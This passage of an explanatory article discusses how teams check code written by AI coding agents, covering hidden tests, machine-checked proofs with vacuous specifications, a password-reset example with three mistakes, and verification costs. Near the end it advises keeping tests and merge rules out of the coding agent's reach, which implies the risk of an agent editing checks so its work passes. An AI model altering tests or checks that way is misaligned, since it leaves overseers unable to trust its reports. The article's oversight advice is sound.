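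On programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests still detected more of the logic bugs (93.6%) than any single agent's tests did (91.9% to 93.2%). A team should therefore add an agent's tests to its existing suite instead of replacing the suite. The team will also find it harder to confirm an agent's findings than in a contest, where many correct solutions can supply the expected answer. The shop has only one program, so when an agent finds a suspicious input, a person may have to decide what the right result is.

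### What a proof adds

A machine-checked proof covers every possible input, not only the ones that tests try. The programmer or an agent writes a formal specification, a precise condition the program must meet, and a program called a verifier checks a proof that the code always meets it. Agents have become good at producing these proofs. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports verified versions of 725 of the 782 programs in one benchmark.

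A proof is only as useful as the condition it proves. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification says only that the result must not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

Many specifications are even weaker. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming tasks using an earlier team's method, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a named part of a specification, and 94.7% stated no condition on the result. For those, the verifier had proved basic properties, such as that the program finishes. The researchers' own system required a link to a named specification, but 11% to 15% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Faults in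 translation or in the tests may explain some of these failures.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar gap for the proof language Lean. At least one of three coding agents produced certified code for 109 of 161 tasks, but the audit accepted the result end to end for only 63. According to *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the difficulty shifts to turning an informal request into the right specification as agents get better at proofs.

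For the password reset, a proof could show that no link older than 30 minutes works. Such a proof is worth having for a small, critical piece of code, but someone still has to decide whether 30 minutes is the right limit.

### A password reset with three mistakes

Suppose the coding agent finishes the feature with three mistakes. The code stores each link's expiry time but never checks it. The page shows "no such account" when someone enters an unknown address, so a stranger can find out who shops there. The link goes to the address in the shop's database, but the sales team keeps wholesale customers' current addresses on a separate list, so a buyer who no longer works for a wholesale customer could still reset that customer's password.

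The agent's own tests request a link, use it and log in with the new password. They all pass.

| Mistake | Hidden tests | Fresh reviewer | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired links work | Stop it | May also notice it | May also notice it |
| The page reveals who is a customer | Miss it | Likely to stop it | May notice it |
| Links go to outdated addresses | Miss it | Misses it | Stops it only by knowing or asking |

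The statement sets a 30-minute limit, so a hidden test moves the clock forward 31 minutes and tries the link. The link still works, so the test fails and the platform blocks the merge. The agent learns that a 31-minute-old link broke the second guarantee and adds the missing check.

The statement doesn't mention unknown addresses, so every hidden test now passes. The reviewing agent tries the page with a known address and an unknown one and gets different replies. A capable reviewer has a good chance of recognising the problem because it is a familiar security mistake, but may miss it by only reading the code. The responsible person has another chance to catch it when following a request from input to output. Once the agent has fixed the page, the team updates the statement to require identical replies and adds a test for this to the suite.

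The use of outdated addresses is the mistake most likely to go undetected. The tests, the reviewer and any proof all rely on the database being correct, and nothing in the project mentions the sales team's list. The person approving the statement could catch the mistake by asking the sales team how it handles customers' addresses. Otherwise the feature goes live, and the team may not learn of the mistake until someone complains. The team can then record where the current addresses are, so that the next agent doesn't send invoices to the old ones.

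### The cost, and what a solo developer can leave out

The bill for AI models is only part of the cost of agent-written code. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes dividing what a team spends on checking and rework by what it spends on generating the code, and calls this ratio the "verification tax." If an agent writes a change for $5 and the tests, reviews, security checks and rework cost $20, the ratio is 4. A low ratio isn't necessarily good, because a team can achieve it by skipping checks.

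The automated parts of the arrangement are fairly cheap. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3. The most thorough independent tests in Sion and April's study used 126,000 tokens, which would cost less than $2 at the $15 per million output tokens that Otterson paid for an earlier model in the same series. A ten-minute review by an engineer who costs $100 an hour comes to about $17, and writing a good statement of behaviour may take longer than the review. Larger projects will need more automated review, more testing and more of the engineer's time.

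Extra agents are often poor value. In Yang and colleagues' study, instructions to explore more thoroughly raised detection by up to 5.8% for about 10% more money, while using several agents raised it by 2.8% on average at 3.7 times the cost. In three of Abdo and Brom's projects, the reviewing agent used about half of its tokens to recheck documents after a review had found nothing serious. Six of those 30 repeat reviews reported a serious defect, though the documents had changed in between.

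A developer working alone should write down the expected results before the agent starts, then have an agent in a new conversation turn them into tests that the coding agent can't edit. An agent in another new conversation can review the change and try the software. The hosting platform can block merges until the tests pass, provided the coding agent can't change that rule, and the developer can record lessons for later work in a short file of notes. Most changes don't need panels of agents, a second company's model or formal proofs. Requiring approval from another account is pointless if the same person controls both.

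A developer who is short of time should read the tests' expected results before the code, because a wrong expected result makes every later check unreliable. For a feature that handles passwords, payments or private data, it is also worth asking or paying someone else to look, since the developer who wrote the statement is unlikely to notice what it leaves out.
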